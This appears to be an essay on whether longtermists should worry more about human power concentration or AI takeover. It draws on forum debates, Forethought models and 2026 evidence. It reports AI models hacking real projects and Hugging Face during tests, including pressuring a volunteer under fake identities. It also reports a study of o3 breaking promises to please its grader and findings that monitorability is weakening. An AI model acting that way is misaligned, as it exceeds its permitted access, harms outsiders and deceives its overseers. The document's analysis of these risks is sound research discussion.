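Fanatics may be the hardest to correct. *David Althaus's Shortform* suggests that some would regard giving up their beliefs as the greatest possible evil. They might use AGI to make reality fit those beliefs instead.

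### Why ten thousand rulers might be better than one

If no single ruler can be relied on to reflect, spreading power among people with different values might help. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models how many people should hold power for the best chance of a near-ideal future. The results suggest between 10,000 and a million, if those people differ as much as randomly chosen humans do.

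Much of the benefit comes from moral trade, in which people with different values strike a deal that gives each side more of what it cares about. Forethought imagines three types of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas", named after the compassionate figures of Buddhism, want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings. "Rivals" want just as many galaxies, but for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves. "Easygoers" want a pleasant life in the Milky Way and care little about anything beyond it.

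Suppose these people buy space at auction. Easygoers bid up the price of nearby stars, and bodhisattvas and rivals split the cheap, distant galaxies, which contain nearly all the resources. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals with equal wealth, the future achieves *B*/(*B* + *R*) of its possible value. If a share *p* of people are bodhisattvas, a share *q* are rivals, and *N* people hold power, the expected value is

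*p*/(*p* + *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*]

The part in square brackets is the chance that the group includes at least one bodhisattva or rival. The table's middle column assumes that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. The last column adds the main drawback of diversity that Forethought identifies, the risk of including a "destroyer" who ruins everything, for example by setting off a physical catastrophe that spreads across space. It assumes that one person in a million is a destroyer and that one destroyer is enough to ruin everything.

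| People holding power | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

A lone ruler does badly here because almost everyone is an easygoer, and an easygoer who owns everything has nobody to trade with. With these rates, the best number of powerholders is about 27,000. Forethought considers a wide range of destroyer rates and arrives at about 10,000. It also thinks one person is rather unlikely to be able to do so much damage, so it gives this risk less weight than the benefits of having more powerholders.

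The rates are guesses, and Forethought's range for bodhisattvas is from one person in four to one in a million. If a quarter of people were bodhisattvas and another quarter were rivals, five powerholders would be enough to achieve 48% of the possible value, and adding thousands more would barely increase that share.

Bargains can also help when nearly everyone wants the distant galaxies for private purposes. Suppose each person values a shared good, such as a universe of happy beings, at a fraction *m* of their favourite private good. Nobody acting alone would give up private resources for the shared good. But if *N* people each give up one unit, each gets a shared good worth *Nm* units to them, so the deal is worthwhile once *N* is at least 1/*m*. If people value the shared good at a thousandth of their private good, a thousand of them have reason to cooperate, but a ruling circle of ten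 does not. Having more people can also make worse deals possible, because those who share a narrower goal, such as national glory, may prefer to cooperate only with one another.

A third benefit is better reflection. Ten or a hundred equals could challenge one another in ways that a dictator's dependants would not dare to challenge him, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who argues for a rare but important moral insight. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse also think bargains between people with different moral views could lead to a near-best future.

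Diversity among powerholders has other drawbacks. Those who disagree may fight, and cousin_it warns that rulers who spend resources on ordinary people would lose to competitors who don't. Herd worries more that if many people had AI able to invent new weapons, the most vicious would strike first, and that preventing this would require total surveillance. This is a strong objection to giving thousands of people their own superintelligence, but a weaker one to giving them a vote over what a single superintelligence does. Herd agrees that a ruling group under democratic direction would be much better than a single ruler.

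The models may make small groups look better than they are. Staff who staged a coup together would probably share a background and an outlook, so 25 of them might add little more diversity than one. Forethought also leaves out the unfairness of such rule and the bad character of people likely to seize power. Because of these omissions, Forethought thinks the best number of powerholders is higher than its models suggest.

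### Would AI rulers be worse?

Longtermists who accept that human rulers could waste the future still need to know whether AI rulers would waste more of it. In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) describes himself as "honestly leaning towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad", though he is not confident in this view.

Davidson expects the average AI system to meet human moral standards better than the average person does, because of how each acquires its values. He argues that evolution favored humans who were selfish when they could get away with it, and that people often still benefit from selfishness. Developers, however, reward AI systems for being kind, patient and honest, and can watch them far more closely than any society watches its members.

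The relevant comparison, though, is between an AI that seizes power and a person who does. Davidson separates two goals of AI training: making the AI accept human control and giving it good values. An AI takeover would mean that developers had failed at the first, but he considers it only moderate evidence that they had failed at the second. A human who seized power would probably be unusually ruthless, and might be sadistic or vengeful, which he thinks is less likely in an AI.

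He also describes how this could go wrong if developers increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward efficiency and success, with only a little training in kindness. The resulting systems might care about making steady progress or writing tidy code, and fill the universe with something of almost no value to humans.

Several replies in the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's note argued that an AI's good behaviour does not show that it has good values. A sufficiently capable AI would behave well during training whatever its goals, because good behaviour earns rewards and avoids correction. AI systems trained by trial and error have also often learned goals their developers never intended. On this view, Davidson is right if alignment is easy but not if it is hard.

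That is a serious problem for his conclusion, because most AI takeovers would presumably happen if alignment is hard. Suppose easy and hard alignment are equally likely, and the chance of a takeover is 5% if alignment is easy and 50% if it is hard. Then 91% of takeovers happen where alignment is hard, which is where the AI's values are likely to be worst. One commenter partly defended Davidson, arguing that people deciding whether to work on alignment should compare worlds where it only just fails with worlds where it only just succeeds, and that an AI whose alignment only just fails may keep some human values.

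Other commenters argued that a human ruler would at least keep people alive, because most of what humans want beyond food and shelter involves other humans, such as their love, admiration or fear. That would be little comfort to people whose ruler wanted them to cower. Another participant thought an uncaring dictator might replace people with AI companions that were funnier, friendlier and more attractive.

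Human rulers may also care little about what happens far away. One commenter expected the area around a dictator to be bad but most of the universe to be fairly good, since few power-seekers have strong preferences about other galaxies. Someone replied that a ruler who wanted to live as long as possible would turn all reachable matter into energy stores. Even if a dictator had no interest in distant galaxies, they could become good only if the dictator let others use them.

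Preventing a human takeover could backfire if it would be much less bad than an AI takeover. A reader of Davidson and colleagues supposed that a human takeover loses 10% of the future's value, that an AI takeover loses all of it, and that the first prevents the second. A human takeover would then be an improvement whenever the chance of an AI takeover was above 10%. Another participant objected that a successful coup would be evidence that alignment was working, since the AI systems had handed power back to the person who gave the orders, so the AI takeover it seemed to prevent might have been unlikely anyway. Davidson agreed that people should check whether each safeguard against coups makes an AI takeover more likely, but he doesn't think such safeguards typically do.

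### How the answer depends on ethics

Two people could agree about what a dictator would do and still disagree about how bad it would be. On an undemanding view, common-sense utopia is close to ideal, while on a demanding view it achieves almost none of the possible value. Suppose a mild dictator keeps everyone content but never uses the rest of space. The table gives illustrative values on a scale from 0 for total extinction to 1 for the best feasible future.

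| View | Free civilisation | Mild permanent dictatorship | Lost through dictatorship | Lost through extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undemanding | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Demanding | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

On the undemanding view, extinction is eight times as bad as the dictatorship. On the demanding view, they are almost equally bad, because both lose nearly everything a free civilisation would have achieved. Ruiz drew a similar contrast in reply to Hutchinson, arguing that if a good future is easy to reach, extinction is the one lock-in that really matters. But on the demanding view, the dictatorship is a great loss only if free people would have done much better. If they too would have achieved only 0.01, the dictatorship would make the long-run future no worse, however much its subjects hated it.

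Neither row allows for a future worse than extinction. Longtermists call risks of suffering on an astronomical scale "s-risks", and a cruel ruler is one possible cause. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, warned that malevolent people with advanced technology could create such risks. Althaus later added fanaticism as another possible cause in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*. A sadist might enjoy inflicting suffering, while a fanatic might consider it a moral duty to punish "wrongdoers", who could include most of humanity.

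Matthew Rendall suggested to Hutchinson that concern about suffering might explain why longtermists now focus less on extinction. People who give more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness will worry less about an empty universe and more about a dystopia. Rendall also mentioned the view that most wild animals' lives are not worth living. On that view, an AI takeover that ended all sentient life might be less bad than a pandemic that killed only humans, because humans may be wild animals' best hope of help.

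Hutchinson replied that longtermists were already discussing both topics fairly widely before 2015. She doubted that people would spread Earth's kind of wild-animal suffering to other planets. She accepted that s-risks give a stronger reason to care less about extinction, but thought the best arguments for them concerned AI alignment rather than humans in power. More attention to s-risks would therefore not explain a shift towards worrying about human rulers.

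Her reply is convincing about the timing, but Althaus's argument gives some reason to fear humans more than AI. An AI with strange goals would have no particular reason to want anyone to suffer, though it might cause suffering as a by-product or use it as a threat. Some humans do want others to suffer, and a superintelligence that obeyed them could make that happen on any scale.

Even a small chance of vast suffering could make permanent rule worse than extinction. Suppose there is a 5% chance (the middle of Herd's range) that a dictator creates a future of vast suffering, and that the dictator otherwise rules mildly. On the undemanding view, extinction would be preferable only if the suffering were more than about 13 times as bad as the best feasible future is good. On the demanding view, a mild dictatorship is worth so little that the suffering would need to be only about a fifth as bad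 as the best future is good.

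## What changed in the world, and does it justify the shift?

Hutchinson suggested three changes in the world that might have led longtermists to worry more about human rulers. AI systems understood what people want better than many had expected. AI was improving fast but without a sudden leap, so ambitious people would have time to plan. And the US government was in a worse state than people might have expected it to be in when powerful AI arrived. She wrote in May 2026, and events since then have weakened the first point, the hope about alignment, more than the other two.

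### Understanding what people want

A decade ago, it seemed possible that an advanced AI would not grasp human goals and would pursue something alien. Language models learn from human writing and can now work out what a person means by a short, vague request. Hutchinson noted that even when they misbehave, their aims are often easy to recognise, as when they cheat to finish a task. If developers can make AI do what they intend, the main danger comes from the people who control it.

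Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses similar evidence to argue against the fear of AI takeover. He accepts that power would help an AI achieve almost any goal, but denies that the AI would therefore seize it. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To justify the fear of takeover, someone would have to show that many AI systems would want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and thinks nobody has established it.

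Thorstad tested a famous example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. He gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the same goal and asked whether it would consider doing this. The model refused immediately and gave sensible moral reasons.

The refusal is good evidence that the model understood what people want, but much weaker evidence about what a model would do halfway through a long task, when breaking a rule would help it succeed. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that the model ruled out one method of attack because real-world harm was "completely off the table". It then attacked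 a real software project that it had mistaken for part of the test, using fake identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code. For a while it was unsure whether the project was a simulation, but it continued even after concluding that the consequences were real.

Other incidents that summer were similar. OpenAI models escaped from a test and spent a weekend hacking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get the answers to the problem they were working on, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic also broke into other organisations' systems after an outside testing company mistakenly gave them internet access. According to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), rogue agents breached hundreds of corporate and government systems during the year.

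The incidents Transformer describes all happened during tests of hacking ability, on models without the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions. The models were trying to finish tasks that people had set them, so the incidents don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. But they undermine the inference that models will behave morally if they understand morality, and much of the optimism about alignment depends on that inference.

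### Learning to please the grader

An experiment at OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research gives a possible reason for the gap. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

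To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed the two preferences. The researchers used training because a model that read these claims in its instructions might have disbelieved them or suspected a test. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

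They ran this on two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in the same training run.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was far more sensitive to its guess about what the grader would reward, and its written reasoning often made the choice explicit. Both versions came from a run without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that the public used. The trend was also stronger on some tasks than others. Still, Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning, and they doubt that more varied training would remove it. A model that correctly guesses what each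 grader will reward will score well in every setting, so the training won't correct this behavior.

A model like this needs to understand people very well to predict what they will reward. As models get better at understanding people, a misaligned one can therefore become harder to recognise. This weakens Hutchinson's explanation, though it doesn't restore the old fear of an AI with incomprehensible goals.

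The implications for human power grabs are less clear. Someone planning to rule through AI needs systems that obey, and a system that optimizes only for high scores might stop obeying once nobody could grade or correct it. Until then, it would serve whoever controlled the grader. An AI company's leaders ultimately decide what the graders reward, so this flaw could make models more useful to an executive plotting a coup, though less trustworthy after the coup succeeded.

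Developers also rely on catching bad behaviour as it happens, often by having a second AI read an agent's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), an AI Security Institute report dated 2 December, states that alignment is not solved. It tracks the properties of new models that make such monitoring possible and finds that many are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. That is bad news about both dangers, because inspectors looking for a secret loyalty to a chief executive in an AI would presumably need many of the same tools.

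### Christiano's coin flip

Paul Christiano helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military.

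He put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the true probability is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to go as fast as possible, but he thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He stressed that any such number is subjective, since there is no model or set of past cases to calculate it from. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

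The comparison with human rulers depends heavily on Christiano's condition. If nonplus's 23% estimate is right and alignment succeeds whenever AI does not take over, rule by a few people is more likely than an AI takeover only when the chance of takeover, given superintelligence, is below about 19%. A coin flip is far above that threshold. Christiano's 15% isn't directly comparable with the threshold, because it covers only three years and includes the chance that nobody builds superintelligence in that time. His implied estimate given superintelligence must be higher than 15%, and may well be above 19%.

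One of these dangers could also make the other more likely. Bella, another forum user, who replied to Hutchinson, suggested that a totalitarian ruler might hand more control to the AI that kept the regime in power, making it easier for that AI to take over. If so, some totalitarian regimes would end with AI in control, and preventing such regimes would help prevent AI takeovers.

Christiano's warning is a reason to keep prioritizing AI takeover over human power grabs. It gives much less support to the older focus on extinction, because he defines takeover by who is in control. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon afterwards. But he would still regard a takeover that killed nobody as the end of human self-determination, and MacAskill fears much the same loss.

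The evidence from late 2026 doesn't show that longtermists were wrong to shift when they did. 80,000 Hours raised power concentration in its ranking in 2025, and Hutchinson wrote two months before the Hugging Face incident. But longtermists who shifted because alignment looked manageable now have a good reason to shift partly back toward extinction risk.

### Is AI improving at the dangerous speed?

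Hutchinson's second explanation depends on AI improving at an intermediate speed, so that a few well-placed people might see what was coming and plan to seize power before institutions could respond. If AI went from nearly useless to superintelligent in a few days, nobody would have time to work out how to use it that way. If the change took many decades, governments and courts could adapt.

The best evidence about the speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. They estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research and was confident that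 faster growth in computing power for training had not caused it.

In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but the whole company plainly did not move 12 times as fast. The 1.9 figure is more reliable, but it is based on benchmark scores and comes from a single company.

Progress at 1.9 times the old speed is fast, but far from a leap within days, so it fits Hutchinson's middle case well. It also means that a company or government with a short lead in time could have a large advantage in what its systems can do. If two companies follow the same path six months apart, the one in front is ahead by more than 11 months of progress at the old speed.

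Outsiders also learn about this progress late. Anthropic had not released the models responsible for much of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. The acceleration surprised even informed observers. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 15% to 30% that year. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, and Anthropic removed some of the most informative evidence from METR's own report. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Anthropic co-founder defended the removal by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster.

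That may be a good reason for secrecy, but the result is close to the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors worry about. METR's investigation doesn't suggest that anyone at Anthropic plans to misuse that access. The company invited the investigators in, and while they were working there, its chief executive, Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. People planning to seize power would not usually ask for outside scrutiny and a slowdown, although a public call is easy to make and Anthropic kept accelerating afterward.

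The middle case might not last. METR saw no sign of major bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration. Christiano expects AI to become able to do all AI research by itself in several months to several years (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). After that, he thinks, six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the past decade (reported by Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). Such rapid change would leave developers much less time to align each new system, and would also leave plotters little time unless they had planned in advance.

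In an interview that Mowshowitz summarised in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano said that existing methods of governance are probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong. The pace of progress is therefore a strong reason to worry about institutions falling behind. It is a weak reason to worry more about human rulers than about AI, because faster progress helps a would-be dictator but also makes the dictator's AI more likely to disobey.

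### Has American government become more dangerous?

Hutchinson is concerned about two problems in the United States. The federal government seemed unusually opposed to AI safety laws, which could leave company executives with too much power. It also seemed less respectful of the separation of powers, which could leave the president with too much. These problems can call for opposite remedies. Giving the White House control over AI companies would restrain the executives, but it would strengthen the president, and heads of government feature in more than half of the risk that nonplus estimated.

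The evidence for weak regulation is fairly good. In October 2025 Senator Ted Cruz and the AI industry were pressing for a federal law to override state AI laws, according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. A year later, KSL reported that the Trump administration was encouraging AI companies to police themselves on safety, and the president opposed Amodei's call for a slowdown. But the industry had met some resistance in Congress, where supporters of overriding state laws had failed to find even 50 Senate votes for a moratorium.

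In September 2026 leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, known as the White House Accord. Two months later OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its models and safeguards, and presented this as meeting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considered the claim plausible and welcomed the choice of assessors, but noted that the agreement fell short of a separate promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

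The assessors' independence has limits. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can interview and can withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons, while Transluce, another of the four, can see only models and documents that OpenAI has approved, as Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). However, Apollo can publish unfavourable findings and explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

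The choice of question is a bigger limitation for anyone worried about human rulers. Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. A model secretly loyal to the developer's chief executive might be doing exactly what that executive intended. The assessment might uncover such a loyalty by accident, but its main purpose is to reduce the risk from misaligned AI. Voluntary commitments also depend on the goodwill of the companies and the president, and nonplus estimates that an alliance between the two is one of the most likely routes to extreme power concentration.

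The midterm elections of November 2026 affect the separation of powers more directly. Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. A Congress led by the president's opponents has stronger reasons to hold hearings, demand documents and refuse money for projects it distrusts. That makes it harder for a president to gain control of advanced AI unnoticed, though the president can still veto new laws, and Congress could do little if the executive branch ignored it. The result is also mildly reassuring about the state of American democracy, because the governing party lost a national election and must give up control of both houses.

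These events give some reason to worry less about the United States than Hutchinson did in May. They barely reduce the danger from an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, which is the other large route in nonplus's estimate. American politics can change every two years, and an argument about the next million years should not normally depend on who holds Congress. This one does only because powerful AI may arrive very soon. Anyone who expects superintelligence around 2045 should give the present administration much less weight than someone who expects it by 2028.

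### Reasons that explain the shift without justifying it

Hutchinson was wary of changing her priorities too much, because longtermists might also have shifted for reasons that have little to do with the size of the risks. One was the dispute at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman, he returned within days, and most of the board members then left. OpenAI had presented itself from the beginning as a project to keep AI safe. The dispute drew attention to the possibility that some of the most important people in AI might be seeking power, and Hutchinson thought this made the danger harder to ignore, even for people who had already expected it in theory.

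A vivid event can be evidence, though usually weaker evidence than it feels like. Suppose someone already thought it 70% likely that no nonprofit board could restrain a leading AI company. They expected the chief executive to win a dispute like the one between Altman and OpenAI's board 90% of the time if boards were powerless, and 50% if they were not. Altman's return should raise their 70% to about 81%. If they went from barely thinking about the problem to making it their top priority, most of that change came from something other than this evidence.

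Growing political division in the United States may have had a similar effect by making the defence of democracy feel more urgent. Concern about power concentration also brings longtermists more allies, because many people who doubt that AI will kill everyone readily believe that a few people could abuse it. The commenter jackva thought this broader public appeal could explain the entire shift.

There is plenty of evidence that concerns about power appeal to the public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes public anger at AI executives who seem to answer to nobody, and widespread fear of job losses and mass surveillance. By contrast, a March 2026 protest outside AI companies' offices, whose organisers focused on superintelligence, drew at most a couple of hundred people. The article argues that these everyday worries could finally get existential risk onto the political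 agenda. Campaigners who accept that argument have an incentive to talk about power first, whatever they privately consider the greatest danger.

Experts outside longtermism also take the concentration of power seriously. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked a panel of 272 people from 37 countries to name their top three concerns from a list of 24 AI risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8% naming them, and the centralisation of power came second, with 23.5%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The panel also thought centralisation had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with cost-effective precautions. But the panel's definition of catastrophe included serious damage to democracy, or losses above $100 billion, and a society could recover from either, so the survey doesn't show that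 the harm is likely to be permanent.

Deference may have spread the change further. Hutchinson was inclined to give risks other than extinction somewhat more priority than before, but feared that she was partly following the "general zeitgeist" without fully understanding the reasons for it. This is a real danger because a handful of people at Forethought and 80,000 Hours have produced so much of the work. If fifty people adopt a view because they trust the same five researchers, their agreement adds almost nothing to what those five had already shown. Ruiz suggested that longtermists' backgrounds may also have played a part. Many are philosophers with no special expertise in aligning AI, so they can contribute more to a debate about values and institutions, which may make that debate seem more central than it is.

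Ben Millwood offered a more innocent explanation in his reply to Hutchinson. He had worried about extinction at first, then about more outcomes as he thought in more detail about how things could go wrong. He guessed that the community had done the same, starting with simple stories in which an all-powerful AI kills everyone and gradually adding more precise ones.

A change of this kind is justified if the simple stories left out real dangers. Davidson and his co-authors' work on hidden loyalties, for example, described a way to seize power that few people had thought through. But the general idea was old, since Bostrom had warned in 2002 about a small group controlling the first superintelligence. A detailed story can also make a danger feel more likely without making it so. If someone had already given a 10% chance to people misusing AI to take over, learning of five ways to do it should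 raise that estimate only if those ways are easier than they had assumed.

Forethought's case for better futures depends on the argument about lost value, which predates the shift. When Ruiz suggested that longtermists now care more about the gap between an ordinary surviving future and the best one, Hutchinson replied that the argument had been around for a long time. She recalled the researcher Ben Garfinkel suggesting in the late 2010s that this gap might be much larger than the gap between an ordinary future and extinction. Because the argument had been available for years, it can't by itself explain why people changed their minds in the mid-2020s.

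The argument could explain the timing if many more people had recently read it, which is plausible after *Better Futures*. Those readers may have been right to change their minds, since hearing an argument late doesn't make it weaker. But longtermists who had known and weighed it since 2018 would need a newer reason to change theirs, such as evidence about how hard alignment is. Since the summer of 2026, that evidence has mostly favoured turning back towards AI takeover.

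## Where would one more person or dollar do the most good?

Even if AI takeover is the larger danger, one more person might do more good by working on power concentration, because so few people already do. Effective altruists usually compare problems by their scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Neglectedness is how little effort already goes into it, and tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in effort would solve. Multiplying the three gives a rough estimate of how much good the next person or dollar would do.

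Suppose alignment has an even chance of success. Misaligned superintelligence is then a little over four times as likely as rule by fewer than 25 people, on nonplus's figure. Suppose also that the two outcomes are equally bad, and that 1,000 people work on misalignment and 50 on power concentration. One more person adds 0.1% to the effort on misalignment or 2% to the effort on power concentration. If the problems are equally tractable, that person does four to five times as much good working on power concentration. But if alignment has only a 10% chance of success, misaligned superintelligence is 39 times as likely as rule by fewer than 25 people, and the same person does about twice as much good working on misalignment.

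Pessimism about alignment can also make it seem less tractable. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker who took part in Tremlett's symposium, pointed out that alignment research makes a difference only if the problem is neither hopeless nor so easy that someone will solve it anyway. A pessimist can still try to stop anyone from building superintelligence, as Colbourn does.

The method also assumes that a 1% increase in effort achieves as much in a tiny field as in a large one. The first people in a new field may find easy successes that nobody has looked for, or they may spend years working out what to do.

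### Will everyone else prevent extinction?

It matters how neglected a problem will be, as well as how neglected it is now. OscarD suggested at the symposium that far more people want to prevent extinction than want to improve the distant future. This should make work on extinction easier, because it has more allies, but it also makes that work less neglected. MacAskill agreed with this framing and thought neglectedness mattered more than ease.

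MacAskill supported this with a calculation. The US government values a "statistical life" at around $10 million, based on what Americans are willing to pay to reduce their own risk of death. The country has about 340 million people, so a 0.1 percentage point cut in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all saves 340,000 lives in expectation. At $10 million each, that is worth $3.4 trillion, though he said only "over $1 trillion".

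He didn't expect anyone to spend such sums. He took the figure as a sign of how much people would want to prevent a catastrophe once they believed it could happen, and he expected them to act as evidence of the danger grew. By contrast, he thought hardly anyone would ever pay to ensure that people use other star systems well, or that a misaligned AI creates a somewhat better future after killing everyone. Some people might even resist the best policies if they required sacrifices from those now in power.

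Two participants objected to the $10 million figure. Christopher Clay thought it had more to do with a government's wish to avoid blame than with public opinion, and noted that governments spend much more per life on air safety than on preventing disease. Tremlett saw it as a figure that a department uses to choose between investments. He argued that the US government would spend far more than $10 million to free a hostage and probably passes up cheaper ways of saving lives. He doubted that a number designed for small trade-offs could be used to value avoiding extinction.

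Their objections are good ones, but MacAskill's argument would hold with a much lower figure. Even at $100,000 per life, the total would be $34 billion. A bigger problem is that people may not act on what they supposedly want. In a footnote to his later essay *How to make the future better*, MacAskill writes that the world is not much better prepared for a pandemic than it was before COVID-19, and in some ways worse prepared. COVID-19 was as clear a warning as anyone could expect, but it did not prompt the effort his argument predicts.

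His argument also applies better to distant galaxies than to power concentration. Most people would strongly dislike living under a dictator, so they have a selfish reason to prevent a coup, just as they do to prevent a pandemic. In Tremlett's discussion thread, one user pointed out that nearly every political movement tries to steer humanity in a better direction. Derek Shiller replied that very few of them are thinking about a world in which AGI is commonplace. If that changes, power concentration could attract mainstream effort quickly, and the reason to join now would be to do useful work before others arrive.

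### Can anyone improve the future on purpose?

Like many voters in the debate week, Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, doubted that people could do much to improve the far future. In a one-sentence comment that gave no reasons, he wrote that increasing the value of good futures was "probably higher importance, but much less tractable".

In *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, David Manheim (2025) gives reasons to think that improving a surviving civilisation is harder than reducing existential risk. People know the most likely sources of existential risk and have some idea of how to reduce them, if only by not causing them. By contrast, the possible futures of a surviving civilisation are open-ended, and nobody has mapped them. Societies and their morals change in complicated ways, so an action that helps in one future may do harm in another, and we can't tell which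 of those futures is more likely. There are also few historical examples of people deliberately guiding a civilisation over thousands of years.

Other users questioned both halves of this comparison. NunoSempere noted that the review Manheim cited for the known causes of extinction warns of deep uncertainty, because every plausible cause is either historically very rare or unprecedented. Nick Laing agreed with Manheim about grand plans but listed movements that deliberately improved the future, including the abolition of slavery, women's suffrage and the ban on poison gas. Those campaigners mostly sought a specific change in law or custom in their own time.

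Laing's examples suggest that Manheim's objection is much stronger against trying to improve humanity's values in general than against a law on who may command military robots. Nobody needs to predict the next million years to see that one person should not control all military robots. However, a law passed now affects the far future only if it is still in force, or has already had its intended effect, when a lock-in occurs.

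John replied to Manheim that if people can build powerful AI agents whose goals they understand and which change only in predictable ways, they can predictably affect everything those agents later do. Manheim answered that this is an argument for work on alignment, which most people would regard as much closer to preventing existential risk.

MacAskill had responded to similar doubts two days before Manheim's post. He argued that tractability varies less between problems than scale or neglectedness does. He also argued that work on better futures has many separate parts, and that it would be surprising if all of them were hopeless. Finally, he said that when little is known about a problem, it usually has a fair chance of being tractable, which justifies at least enough work to find out.

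That last point supports a small investment more than a large one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that power concentration is as tractable as misalignment and a 90% chance that nothing can be done about it. In the earlier example with even odds on alignment, one more person would then do about half as much good on power concentration as on misalignment. But a few dozen people might find out which is true, and if power concentration proves tractable, the next thousand people will know to work on it.

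MacAskill was most swayed by the history of work on AI takeover and engineered pandemics, two fields that longtermists now take for granted. About a decade earlier, he had been very sceptical that anyone could reduce the risk of AI takeover. Almost the only places to work on it were MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and preventing engineered pandemics looked just as unpromising. Researchers then worked out what might help, the technology became clearer, and founders created dozens of organisations that could use money and staff.

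This shows that a field can become able to use more people, but not that it will solve its problem. AI safety, for example, has grown enormously without solving alignment. MacAskill also chose two fields that grew, and there must be others that people abandoned because they never found anything useful to do. His examples are a good reason not to dismiss a young field, but they don't show how likely this one is to succeed.

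### Safeguards against a small group

For power concentration, there are at least specific proposals to examine. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules for legitimate use of AI, technical measures to enforce them, and wider access to powerful systems, so that others can resist anyone who breaks the rules.

Developers could write many of the rules into model specs, the documents that describe how they train an AI to behave. Under these rules, an AI would obey the law and refuse to help anyone stage a coup or plant a hidden loyalty in another AI system. Governments would spread command of military AI among several officials and build it with systems from more than one company. Contracts between companies and governments could contain similar rules, which a government can't change by itself.

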